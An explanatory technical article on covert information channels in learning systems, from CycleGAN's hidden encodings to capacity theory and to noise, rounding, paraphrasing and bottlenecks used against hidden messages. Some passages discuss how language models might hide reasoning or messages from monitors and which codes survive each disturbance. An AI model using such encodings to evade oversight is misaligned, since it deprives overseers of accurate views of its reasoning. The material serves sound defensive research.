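# Using noise, quantization and paraphrasing to close hidden information channels in learning systems

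## How learning systems come to hide information, and what can disturb it

A covert channel carries information between parts of a system without the people who inspect the traffic seeing it. Neural networks can form such channels during ordinary training. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks in which one turns an aerial photograph into a street map and the other turns the map back into a photograph. The rebuilt photograph showed black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked plain grey on the map. The map contained the dots in a hidden encoding, as variations of shade too faint for the eye. Steganography is the practice of concealing a message inside something that looks innocent.

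CycleGAN, the image-translation system, came to hide information through ordinary training, without any plan to do so. Its training objective has two parts. One penalises generated maps that look unlike real maps, as judged by a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell the two apart. The other, the cyclic consistency loss, penalises every difference between the original photograph and the one rebuilt from the map. Many photographs, differing in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, fit the same street map, so a network working from an ordinary map would have to guess these details and would be penalised for each wrong guess. A faint pattern in the map that records where the trees stand lowers the second penalty, and it doesn't raise the first as long as the discriminator fails to detect it. Training adjusts the network that makes the map and the network that rebuilds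 the photograph together, in small steps that lower the total penalty, so the first gradually learns to write such patterns and the second to read them.

So training rewards a covert channel when the components share an objective that rewards passing information and nothing in that objective penalises an invisible route. Chu and colleagues concluded from this case that designers should be careful with any loss function that chains networks together. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes the wider pattern that the case fits: a system can learn a solution that meets the letter of its task without doing what its designers wanted. The same conditions can arise among agents that share a reward, or in a single language model that writes a chain of thought (the reasoning text before its answer) and then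 reads it back.

### Sender, receiver and warden

The usual terms for hidden communication come from the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and stops any that look suspicious. To agree on an escape plan, they must hide it in letters that look harmless. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 148 methods of hiding messages in text, still starts from this problem. In learning systems, the sender is the network that writes the hidden encoding, the receiver is the network that reads it, and the warden is whoever may inspect or alter what passes between them.

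Simmons was thinking of sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report, say, the number of missiles without revealing their location, and each side had to worry that the other's equipment might secretly send out more. In a follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons considered a channel with m bits of open message and r bits of authentication, the extra digits that prove who sent it. The sender can turn l of the r authentication bits into a covert channel without changing the open message, but only r − l bits of authentication remain. With 20 bits of authentication, 8 covert bits would leave 12, so the receiver would have weaker proof of who sent the message.

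A passive warden reads each message and either lets it through or blocks it, while an active warden alters messages on the way. Anderson's 1996 paper *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives the American postal censors of the Second World War as the model of an active warden. The censors deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams.

A passive warden needs to know what innocent traffic looks like to spot something odd. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has this reference for the reasoning of language models, because collecting a sample of clean reasoning would require already being able to tell which reasoning is clean. The paper instead compares how much a text helps the receiver with how much it helps a trusted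 model of similar ability that does not know the code. It defines the steganographic gap as the receiver's benefit minus the trusted model's. If a piece of reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the trusted model's by 10, the gap would be 20 points, and two thirds of the useful information would be available only to the receiver.

An active warden can disturb everything without trying to detect hidden messages. In Anderson's analysis, whether that closes the channel depends on how cleanly the covert part can be separated from the cover. If the two separate cleanly, and the warden understands the medium at least as well as the prisoners do, the warden can close the channel by replacing the covert part with noise. Often they can't be separated this way. Suppose the sender can change some percentage of a picture without visible harm. The warden can change just as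 much, but doesn't know which places carry the message, because a secret key shared by sender and receiver determines them. The disturbance then narrows the channel but doesn't close it.

### Measuring what gets through

Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory, measured information by the number of messages the sender could have chosen from. A choice between two equally likely messages carries one bit, and each doubling of the possibilities adds another, so a choice among N equally likely messages carries log₂ N bits. A teletype with 32 symbols carries five bits per symbol. A writer who can use any of eight synonyms without a reader minding can use that choice to carry three bits of other information.

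Mutual information is the part of this that the receiver actually obtains. Take a sender with two possible messages, "yes" and "no", equally likely, who sends a thousand of them: 1,000 bits. Now let the channel flip one message in a hundred at random. Subtracting ten errors from a thousand gives 990 bits, which is too generous, because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. Shannon subtracted the uncertainty that remains after the message has arrived:

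I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is the message sent and Y the message received, H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X once Y is known. A receiver who sees "yes" is 99% sure that "yes" was sent, which leaves −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), or about 0.081 bits of uncertainty per message. So about 919 of the thousand bits arrive. If the channel flips half the messages, the receiver is still right about 500 times but has learned nothing, because tossing a coin would be right as often.

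Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much information gets through. By the same formula, a receiver who is right 90% of the time obtains 531 bits per thousand messages, and one who is right 60% of the time obtains 29. Even at the lower rate, a sender can still use the channel if the text is long enough.

Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. Capacity is the highest mutual information that any use of the channel can reach, and for hidden encodings it is usually measured in bits per use, per image or per kilobyte of text. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and that above capacity no code does. So a warden who adds random errors does not silence a sender who can spread each bit over many symbols and send more slowly.

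### Surface codes and meaning codes

A surface code hides information in details that do not affect the meaning, such as faint pixel changes or the choice between "can" and "is able to". A meaning code hides information in the content itself, such as which of several valid examples a writer gives or which of several correct methods a solver uses.

Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, give a formal basis for the distinction between hiding information in meaning and hiding it in form. In their model, each meaning can be expressed by a set of forms, and every possible form belongs to exactly one meaning. Suppose there are two meanings with four forms each. A sender who may choose any of the eight forms can send log₂ 8 = 3 bits, one through the choice of meaning and two through the choice of wording. A warden who replaces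 each message with a randomly chosen form of the same meaning destroys the two bits of wording but leaves the one bit of meaning. A meaning code tends to carry less because there are never more meanings than forms. Huo and Xiang prove that hiding at the level of meaning cannot carry more than hiding at the level of form when the two are compared like for like, with no extra tolerance for changes of meaning.

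Some surface codes are made by editing an existing text. Yan and colleagues list methods that alter spaces, punctuation or layout, methods that swap words for synonyms, and methods that restructure whole sentences. Anderson describes a scheme of the last kind. A program computes one secret bit from each sentence of a letter and beeps when the bit is wrong, which happens for about half the sentences. The writer then rephrases the sentence until the beeping stops. No single word carries the message, so a search for suspicious synonyms would find nothing.

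The warden can thoroughly disrupt a surface code it knows. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a program that rewrites synonyms, contractions and active or passive voice into one standard form. In 40 trials on each of four codes built from those choices, the receiver's accuracy fell to chance (51.6%) and the measured mutual information was zero. Running the program again changes nothing, because only one form is left. The result covers only codes whose alternatives were on the program's list.

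Meaning codes resemble an older idea, which Craver (1998) called a supraliminal channel in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*. The warden can see the full content of such a channel but cannot modify it. For example, a warden may read that a story is set in Lisbon but have no grounds for changing the setting to Oslo.

Which details of a message carry meaning depends on what the message is for. Anderson mentions a cartographer who draws a small map from a larger one and has to decide which wiggles of the coastline to keep. The resulting maps all mean the same to a motorist, but not to a sailor. A warden therefore has to decide what the legitimate reader needs before altering a message. Overestimating those needs leaves hidden bits in place, and underestimating them damages the work.

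### Four disturbances

Noise is random change that the sender can neither predict nor control. The wartime censors added noise by shifting the hands of watches sent through the post, since the time on a stopped watch might have been a signal. Noise destroys details smaller than the random change. A random shift of up to ten minutes ruins a code that depends on the exact minute but does little to one that distinguishes morning from evening. In the map experiment, the hidden encoding was so faint that noise of about three grey levels out of 256 was enough to spoil the rebuilt photograph.

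Quantization is rounding to a small fixed set of values, as when a shop rounds every bill to the nearest five cents. Bills of 4.99 and 5.01 both become 5.00, and any message in the last cent is lost. Rounding removes only the differences smaller than a step, so a value that can still take eight levels can carry three bits. Unlike noise, quantization is predictable. Shannon distinguished distortion, in which a fixed rule always turns the same input into the same output, from noise, which requires chance. A sender who knows the rounding rule can choose values that already lie on the permitted steps, which rounding leaves unchanged.

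Paraphrasing is rewriting a text in new words while keeping its meaning. In current experiments, the paraphraser is usually a language model. A wartime censor once changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change had destroyed a code that depended on the choice of word. A paraphraser can also break codes in word order, punctuation and sentence structure, to the extent that it changes them. It does not remove information carried by the text's meaning, such as the news that someone's father had died.

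A bottleneck is a point through which only a limited amount of information can pass. Shannon's example of a short code was the standard greeting telegrams of the 1940s, for which the telegraph office sent a few digits in place of a sentence or two. If the list has 32 greetings, the customer's choice can convey at most five bits. The handwriting, spelling and phrasing of the customer's note are not transmitted, but the choice of greeting is, and two people could have agreed beforehand what number 17 means. A bottleneck inside a neural network limits the total amount of information without selecting which kind passes. Useful and covert information share the same limited capacity, and the training objective determines how it is divided between them.

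### When a channel counts as closed

Residual capacity is the amount of hidden information that can still get through after the warden's disturbance. *Informed stego-systems in active warden context* (2008) defines it for signals as the largest number of bits that a sender can embed in one sample when the warden adds a given level of noise. A warden can reduce residual capacity to zero by replacing every message with a blank page, so it must be reported together with the task cost, which is how much worse the system does its legitimate job under the disturbance.

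The remaining quantity is adaptation, a change in the hidden encoding, through training or experience, that lets it survive a disturbance. Destroying the current code may only lead the system to learn another, so the order of moves matters. In the game that Huo and Xiang analyse, the sender commits to a code and the warden then picks the most damaging alteration. In training, the order is often reversed. An engineer fixes a noise level, and the networks then have thousands of steps in which to find a code that survives it.

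*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) measures much the same things for text: what the receiver recovers, how much the defence alters clean responses, and what an attacker gains by switching codes. Its rewriter stopped nearly all messages hidden in synonyms when it ran on every text, but almost none when it ran only on texts flagged by a cautious detector. There was a trade-off between preserving task performance and reducing the remaining capacity for hidden messages.

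Researchers can study these quantities in several ways. Theory can bound every possible code, including unknown ones, but only for channels simple enough to describe exactly. Training experiments show which codes networks actually learn, and these may fall well short of the bound. Researchers can also plant a message and measure how much of it is recovered, but the result applies only to the code they used. To find codes that nobody planted, they usually disturb the text of an existing model and check whether performance drops. If it does not, either there was no hidden encoding or it survived the disturbance.

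## What theory says noise can and cannot remove

A Gaussian channel adds a random number to every value that passes through it. Most of these numbers are small and a few are large, in the proportions of the bell-shaped normal distribution. Shannon worked out the capacity of such a channel:

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per value

P is the power of the signal, the average of its squared size, and N is the power of the noise, calculated the same way. A sender who moves every pixel value up or down by one grey level has a P of 1. Noise with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 7.7 grey levels has an N of 7.7², or about 59. The amount of information that can get through depends only on the ratio of P to N. If they are equal, it is half a bit per value, and if N is a hundred times P, it is about 0.007 bit. This limit applies to every code whose power stays within P.

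### A faint signal in a noisy image

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has three values per pixel, 196,608 in all. With a hidden signal of one grey level and noise of 7.7, P/N is about 0.017 and the capacity is about 0.012 bit per value. Each value carries very little information, but the whole image can carry up to about 2,400 bits, or some 300 characters of text.

Error-correcting codes recover these small amounts of information by spreading each bit over many values. The crudest is repetition. Suppose the sender and receiver share a secret list of plus and minus signs, one for each value in the image, and the sender uses 534 values for each bit. To send a 1, the sender shifts each of the 534 values by one grey level in the direction on the list, and to send a 0, in the opposite direction. The receiver, who we assume for now has the original image, subtracts it from the noisy one, multiplies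 each difference by its sign on the list and adds up the results. The shifts add up to 534 for a 1 and −534 for a 0, while the noise mostly cancels and typically adds up to about 7.7 × √534, or 178. Because the total shift is three times the typical noise, the receiver gets only about one bit in 740 wrong. At 534 values per bit, the image carries 368 bits. Better codes let every value contribute to many bits at once and come much closer to 2,400 bits.

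Even a very coarse receiver can exploit the image. Suppose it records only whether each value went up or down. The image then becomes a binary channel with some error rate p, and its capacity per value is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event of probability p. (The earlier figures of 531 and 29 bits per thousand messages came from this formula.) With noise of 7.7 grey levels, the receiver misjudges the direction of 44.8% of the values, which is hardly better than tossing a coin, and the image can still carry about 1,500 bits. The capacity reaches zero only at an error rate of exactly 50%.

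Adding noise lowers the capacity but never brings it to zero, because P/N stays above zero for any finite N. Doubling the noise to 15.4 grey levels leaves about a quarter of the capacity, 600 bits. To get below one bit per image, the warden would need noise of about 377 grey levels, which would destroy the picture because the scale from black to white has only 256.

These ceilings assume that P is fixed. If the sender changes each value by two grey levels instead of one, the ceiling under noise of 7.7 rises from 2,400 bits to about 9,300, and at ten grey levels it is about 140,000. Noise therefore restricts a sender only when something else keeps the signal small, such as a person who looks at the image, a discriminator, or a penalty on large values. Without such a constraint, a network can overcome the noise by enlarging its signal, as some autoencoders learn to do.

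In the street-map experiment of Chu and colleagues, noise spoiled the rebuilt photographs. Shannon's formula shows that a signal of one grey level in an image of this size could still carry about 15,000 bits through that noise. The noise broke the network's particular code, but a more robust code of similar strength might have survived.

These figures are upper limits for an idealised channel. They assume that the noise affects each value independently, that the sender can change each value independently, and that both sides use an ideal code of unlimited complexity. They also ignore the rounding of pixel values to whole numbers and the cut-off at black and white. Real noise may block less information than the formula assumes. For example, noise that brightens or darkens whole regions together is easier to estimate and subtract.

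The repetition example assumed that the receiver had the original image, which receivers usually lack. *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* (Cohen and Lapidoth, 2024; first presented in part in 2000) shows that for independent Gaussian values, the capacity is the same whether or not the receiver knows the original. It builds on a result by Costa known as "writing on dirty paper", in which a writer who can see the spots on a sheet chooses strokes that fit around them, and a reader who cannot tell ink from dirt loses nothing. The roofs and trees in a photograph vary by dozens of grey levels, far more than a signal of one level. To work around such variation, the sender has many alternative patterns for each message and picks one that already nearly fits the picture.

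### What rounding leaves

If the warden rounds every value to one of L levels, at most log₂ L bits per value can get through. With eight levels, the limit for the image is 589,824 bits. This limit includes the bits that encode the legitimate picture, so it gives little information about the covert part.

How much a sender can still hide after rounding depends on how far the sender may move each value. Rounding 256 grey levels to eight creates seven boundaries. A sender who may move a value by only one grey level can change the rounded result only if the value is next to a boundary, as 14 of the 256 levels are. If the picture uses all grey levels equally, the sender can still control the rounded result in about 10,800 places.

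Rounding works best when the innocent signal takes only a few values. Cohen and Lapidoth consider one in which each value is either σ above or σ below the average. A warden who rounds every value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than σ, so the sender has to change values enough to flip them. If the average squared change is limited to 1% of σ², the sender can flip one value in a hundred, and the choice of which ones to flip carries at most H(0.01), or 0.08 bit per value. Noise with the same power as the sender's signal would have left half a bit per value.

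### Why the warden does not need to know the code

By the data-processing inequality, altering a message using only the message itself and chance cannot increase the information it carries about a secret. If W is the secret, X the message and Y the altered version, then I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X). A warden can therefore add noise, round or paraphrase without understanding the message and without increasing the leak, though the change may not reduce it either. The same holds for a second disturbance applied after the first.

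The guarantee holds only if the paraphraser has no other source of information about the secret. If a language model works out the answer to a problem while rewriting another model's solution, the rewritten text may contain information that the original lacked.

The inequality also concerns Shannon information, which does not depend on how hard the receiver must work to extract it. Anwar and colleagues instead measure usable information, which counts only what a particular class of decoders can exploit. Encrypting a text may preserve its Shannon information about a fact while making that fact much harder to predict from the text. A French text contains no usable information for someone who reads only English. Translating it into English adds no Shannon information but gives that reader much more usable information. So a paraphraser that tidies up a garbled message could in principle help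 a weak receiver. The capacity formulas assume the strongest possible receiver, so a limited one usually obtains less.

### Hiding as a game

A warden can do more than add noise. O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, modelled hiding as a game between sender and warden, and found that the best hiding corresponds to error-correcting coding and the best attack to data compression. Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, developed the theory with a limit on how much distortion each side may introduce, so that the sender's changes to the cover go unnoticed and the warden's changes leave the result usable. The hiding capacity is the value of this game, the highest rate the sender can guarantee against the warden's best attack. Many of the hiding systems published by then operated far below this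 capacity.

In the Gaussian version that Cohen and Lapidoth solve, the sender commits to a method first, and the warden knows everything about it except the secret key. The average squared change per value is limited to D₁ for the sender and D₂ for the warden. If the warden can only add something to the signal, independent Gaussian noise does the most damage, and the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂), the same formula as before.

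A warden who may alter the signal in any way can do better by shrinking every value towards the average and then adding a smaller amount of noise. This is what an ideal lossy compressor does to a Gaussian signal. Suppose the values in an image have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels and the warden has a budget of 35. After the receiver has scaled the compressed image back up, the hidden signal faces noise of about 49 grey levels, although the warden never moved the values by more than 35 on average. For a hidden signal of one grey level in an image of 196,608 values, the formulas give these ceilings:

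| Warden's budget, in grey levels | Bits per image after added noise | Bits per image after the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 | 2,370 | 2,320 |
| 35 | 116 | 59 |
| 51 | 55 | 0 |

Compression is hardly better than noise unless the warden can tolerate badly damaging the picture. Capacity reaches zero in the last row because a budget of 51 is enough to replace the whole image with uniform grey, whatever the sender has done to it. Cohen and Lapidoth also prove that, among covers with the same variance, independent Gaussian values give the sender the highest capacity, so real photographs can only lower the figures in the right-hand column.

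Messages can still arrive when the capacity is zero. The table assumes that each side must keep within its budget on every image. Cohen and Lapidoth show that if the budgets only have to hold on average, the capacity is zero for any positive budget. Suppose a warden with a budget of 7.7 replaces one image in 42 with uniform grey and leaves the rest alone. The average squared change is the same as before. Because the sender always risks losing the whole image, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare, so the rate of *reliable* communication is zero even though 41 messages in 42 arrive intact.

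The budgets also assume that the sender has to stay close to an original, but a network that writes its own text or draws its own picture has none. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* covers this case for random strings of zeros and ones. If the warden may flip a fraction D₂ of the symbols and the sender is free to choose the whole string, the capacity is 1 − H(D₂), the binary formula again. At 20% flips, that is 0.28 bit per symbol, compared with 0.25 bit for a sender who has to match 60% of a given original. If the warden flips nothing, the free sender can use the entire randomness of the string, one bit per symbol.

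### The square-root law

Wang and Moulin also require a string carrying a message to have exactly the same statistics as an innocent one, so that no test can tell them apart. This does not reduce the sender's capacity for random binary strings, but the requirement is very hard to meet for real images and text. A sender who cannot quite meet it is subject to the square-root law. The number of bits that such a sender can hide without being noticed grows only with the square root of the size of the cover, so four times as many pixels can hide only twice as many bits.

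Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) prove the square root law for additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN) channels in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. When the sender is silent, the warden receives n values of pure noise with average power N. Because the noise is random, the warden's measurement of that power varies by about N√(2/n). To stay hidden, the sender has to keep the signal power P within this variation, so P has to shrink as the message gets longer. For small P/N, Shannon's formula gives about 0.72 × P/N bits per value. With P at its limit of about N√(2/n), n values carry about 0.72 × √(2n) bits, which is very nearly √n.

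For the 196,608 values of the example image, that comes to about 450 bits. The earlier signal of one grey level against noise of 7.7 could carry 2,400 bits, but it would raise the average power by more than five times its usual random variation, so a warden who knew the exact strength of the noise would notice at once.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three real hiding methods on digital images of various sizes against four detectors, and the results followed the law closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proved the law for covers in which each value depends statistically on the one before it, assuming the sender changes values independently of one another. If the sender reproduces the cover's statistics perfectly, the law doesn't apply, and capacity grows in proportion to the cover's size. According to the 2009 paper,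 perfect reproduction is unlikely ever to happen with photographs, because nobody knows their exact statistics. This argument is weaker for a language model, which computes the probabilities of its own text.

The square-root law limits how much a sender can hide without being detected, while the capacity formulas limit how much information can survive a disturbance. A warden who disturbs every message without looking for hidden ones gains nothing from the square-root law, because the sender then has no reason to keep the signal undetectable. During training, this kind of detection limit constrains a network only if something penalises it for odd-looking output, as the discriminator did in the street-map experiment.

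Noise only slightly reduces how much a sender can hide if the sender already limits its changes to avoid detection. On a noiseless line to the receiver, such a sender can hide on the order of √n × log n bits in n symbols through its choice of which symbols to change. Bash and colleagues explain that with noise, the sender loses the log n factor to error correction, leaving about √n bits.

The result is much worse for senders and receivers who share no secret key, for example because they are still trying to agree on one. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) show that the number of errors a warden needs to disrupt their communication grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. In a cover of a million symbols, that is on the order of a thousand errors, a rate of 0.1%, and the rate falls further in longer covers. Spreading the message over a larger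 cover makes it *less* robust, even if the message is short and the warden places the errors at random. An active warden could therefore keep the two parties from agreeing on a key indefinitely, with almost no effect on legitimate users.

Li and Craver's law does not apply when the sender and receiver share a key. Networks trained together, and a model that rereads its own text, are probably closer to having a shared key than to having none, because training has already fitted one to the other. Two separately trained models that have not interacted before are closer to the case the law covers.

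### Keeping only what the use requires

A distortion budget treats all changes of the same size as equally harmful, but which details matter depends on the reader. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) accounts for this by defining Minimal Requisite Fidelity as a level of fidelity that end users still accept but that is low enough to destroy covert communication. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001), describing its work on active wardens, proposed routing all of a network's traffic through them to reduce its fidelity to that level.

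The rule's effect depends heavily on the kind of traffic. Fisk and colleagues call images an unstructured carrier because only human perception determines what matters in them. The warden can add noise up to the point where people object, and the earlier formulas describe what remains. Internet packets are a structured carrier because a written specification fixes the meaning of each field. Random noise would misdirect packets, since one wrong digit in an address sends a packet to the wrong machine. But the warden can use the specification to find differences that have no meaning and remove them, by setting every field that has no function to zero and always using the first of two settings that mean the same thing. Fisk and colleagues conclude that this can completely eliminate certain covert channels.

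Codes that use packet timing are more troublesome, because a warden has to delay packets to even out the timing. Xing, Kang and Chen observe in *NetWarden* that existing defences against network covert channels all slow traffic, and they designed theirs to recover some of the lost speed.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model that reads incident reports and assigns each to one of 16 routes. The reports also contain private details irrelevant to routing. A fixed program extracts the route from the model's message and passes on only that, or a rejection if it finds none. This removes all surface codes in the wording. The receiver used only the route anyway, so every decision stays the same.

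With 17 possible outputs, each message can carry at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. That is more than enough to convey a private yes or no if the sender is willing to misroute reports, so a short list of outputs does not by itself prevent a leak, as Pandey and colleagues point out. The leak closes when the output depends only on the task, because the sender then has nothing to choose. Mistakes reopen it slightly. In their test, 1.4% of the reports were misrouted. They prove that errors at this rate can reveal at most 0.028 bit per message about a private fact that is equally likely to be true or false, even to a receiver who shares a key with the sender. For other kinds of private details, their general formula gives a ceiling of about 0.16 bit per message.

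### Messages that the meaning carries

A paraphraser is also meant to keep what matters and change the rest, but it keeps the entire meaning, which is often more than the task needs. Let m(x) be the meaning of a text x and T(x) its paraphrase. For a perfect paraphraser, m(T(x)) = m(x). If the secret is some function g of the meaning, the receiver can recover it from the paraphrase, because g(m(T(x))) = g(m(x)). Perfect paraphrasing therefore cannot remove a message carried by the meaning, however much it changes the wording.

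Suppose a user asks a model for a prime number below 20. There are eight, so the choice can carry three bits. A paraphraser may turn "19" into "nineteen" or "the largest prime below twenty", but all three bits survive. To remove them, the warden has to change the prime itself. Replacing every valid answer with 2 would close this channel completely. This changes the meaning of the answer, but does no harm to a user who wanted any prime.

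Such a replacement requires knowing which answers are equally good. This is easy for primes below 20. For a proof, a computer program or a plan with a hundred steps, the warden would have to produce an alternative that works just as well, which is close to doing the sender's job. The argument therefore doesn't rule out removing meaning codes, but it shows that removing them requires changing the content, not just the wording.

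Real paraphrasers also make mistakes, which act as noise on a meaning code. If a sender encodes a bit by choosing between two equally good examples, and the paraphraser swaps them one time in twenty, the binary formula gives a capacity of 1 − H(0.05), or 0.71 bit per choice. Tests with planted messages are needed to measure how often meaning codes survive in practice.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn recount that some censors also used a cruder method, deleting innocent-looking sentences or entire paragraphs at random to stop secret messages. Deletion affects meaning codes as well as surface codes, but honest readers lose the deleted text too. A sender can also prepare for deletion by repeating the message in several places. Hopper and colleagues prove that a sender can hide messages from such a warden and still get them through, provided that the warden has limited computing power and changes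 only a limited amount.

### When nothing gets through

A channel has zero capacity when what the receiver sees is statistically independent of the secret, whatever code the sender uses. This means that each possible output has the same probability for every secret. An error rate of exactly 50% meets this condition, as do rounding to a single level, replacing every image with uniform grey, and passing on only an output that the task fully determines. Gaussian noise of finite strength does not meet it, and neither does a paraphraser that preserves meaning when the sender had some choice over that meaning.

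A channel is closed only if no code can carry information through it. When a receiver's guesses fall to chance in an experiment, the result shows only that the tested code no longer works. Closing the channel requires everything the receiver can observe, including a message's length and arrival time, to be independent of the hidden information.

Computer security has dealt with timing channels for decades. Two programs that aren't allowed to communicate can still do so if one slows down a shared part of the machine and the other measures the delay. In 1991 Wei-Ming Hu described "fuzzy time", a defence that Digital Equipment Corporation built into a secure operating system for its VAX computers. It added random errors to every clock available to programs, which made short delays harder to measure and so slowed the covert channel. Legitimate programs lost precise clocks too. The US Department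 of Defense's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, the "Orange Book", classed the bandwidth of a covert channel as high above 100 bits per second and considered a channel below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. They also recommended that the system be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. Even at one bit per second, a channel can leak a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes.

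## Training experiments with image translation networks

CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps. It needs a collection of each, but the photographs and maps do not have to be paired. Four networks train together. The generator F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), the generator G turns a map y into a photograph G(y), and each kind of image has its own discriminator.

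In this notation, the cycle-consistency loss, which penalises differences between the rebuilt photograph and the original, is

‖G(F(x)) − x‖

The networks also translate from map to photograph and back, which adds the loss ‖F(G(y)) − y‖. Each round of training first updates both generators to lower a weighted sum of the discriminators' penalties and these two losses, which usually have a weight of 10, and then updates the discriminators.

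This strongly rewards hiding information. For example, suppose maps show all roofs in the same grey, but in the photographs half the roofs have a brightness of 50 and half have 200. If G cannot distinguish them, any value it outputs between 50 and 200 is wrong by 75 levels on average. One hidden bit per roof removes this error, and F can encode that bit by changing a few pixels by one level. The map discriminator is unlikely to detect the change because, as *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) points out, it is never given a real and a generated map of the same place.

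The hidden content can even be text. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that turned maps into aerial images that looked like ordinary photographs, then recovered the correct town names from them.

### Disturbing a network after training

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN for 500 passes through about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They then added noise z to the generated maps and measured how far the rebuilt photographs moved:

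V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

Across 50 photographs, V came close to its maximum at the three grey levels of noise mentioned earlier. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, had little effect, and V dropped to its minimum once the correlation length reached 2 (apparently in pixels). Most of the hidden signal therefore lay in differences between adjacent pixels rather than in the broad patches that a viewer sees as the map.

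To see how the map encoded the photograph, the researchers edited a tree into a field in the photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the network reconstructed a photograph with both trees, so the parts of the code combine almost independently. Each change spread far beyond the tree, although the map pixels near the tree were enough to rebuild it. Pasting a change into the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree.

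Chu and colleagues could also make a faint change to almost any map so that G produced an aerial photograph of their choice. The change needed became smaller as training went on, which means G was growing more sensitive to tiny differences. This sensitivity also makes the code fragile, because G amplifies faint noise along with the faint signal.

These tests added noise only after training, so neither generator could adapt to it. Chu and colleagues expected that preventing the network from hiding information during training might force it to learn more meaningful translations.

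### Noise during training

Bashkirova and colleagues put the noise inside the training loop. They replaced the cycle loss with

‖G(F(x) + Δ) − x‖

where Δ is low-amplitude Gaussian noise. A code that the noise destroys no longer lowers the loss, so training has no reason to build it. A code that survives the noise still lowers the loss.

The other method adds a "guess" discriminator instead of altering the map. This discriminator receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which one is fake. Because the two images have the same content, traces of a hidden code should be easier to find. It isn't obvious that this discourages hiding, though, since hiding helps produce a perfect reconstruction, which would fool the guess discriminator.

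The researchers could not isolate the hidden signal and acknowledged that they had no direct way to measure how much information it carried. They relied on two indirect measures. Sensitivity to noise is the change in the rebuilt photograph when noise disturbs the finished map, added up over noise strengths from zero to about 26 grey levels. Reconstruction honesty uses rounding. A real label map contains only a few colours, one for each class of object, so they replaced every pixel of the generated map with the nearest permitted colour, written ⌊F(x)⌋, and compared the reconstruction errors:

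‖G(⌊F(x)⌋) − x‖ − ‖G(F(x)) − x‖

If G uses only the permitted colours, rounding changes little and this gap is close to zero. A large gap means G was relying on shades between those colours.

One set of images was 10,000 street scenes from the computer game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA), with label maps that colour each pixel by class, such as road, car or building. The other was Google's aerial photographs and maps. In one GTA scene, plain CycleGAN coloured a car as building and tree, and then rebuilt the car perfectly. In the table, segmentation overlap is the area where the predicted and true classes agree, divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect score is 1.

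| Images and method | Sensitivity to noise | Honesty gap | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, plain CycleGAN | 447 | 27.4 | 0.157 |
| GTA, noise | 94 | 9.2 | 0.167 |
| GTA, guess discriminator | 213 | 11.4 | 0.169 |
| Google Maps, plain CycleGAN | 251 | 21.8 | 0.175 |
| Google Maps, noise | 222 | 12.3 | 0.187 |
| Google Maps, guess discriminator | 235 | 7.5 | 0.184 |

Training with noise cut sensitivity by 79% on GTA but by only 12% on Google Maps, and the honesty gap stayed well above zero on both. Overlap rose only slightly. For comparison, a network trained on matched pairs reached an overlap of 0.337 on GTA and 0.234 on Google Maps.

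In the GTA comparison, the weights on the two cycle losses changed along with the noise. They were both 10 for plain CycleGAN, 5 and 3 for the version with noise, and 1.5 and 1 for the version with the guess discriminator. The researchers used larger weights for plain CycleGAN because, they reported, it translated unreliably with smaller ones. But a smaller weight on the cycle loss also lowers the reward for hiding information, so the noise may not account for all of the fall from 447 to 94. On Google Maps the weights were the same with and without noise, so the modest fall from 251 to 222 is clearer evidence of the noise's effect.

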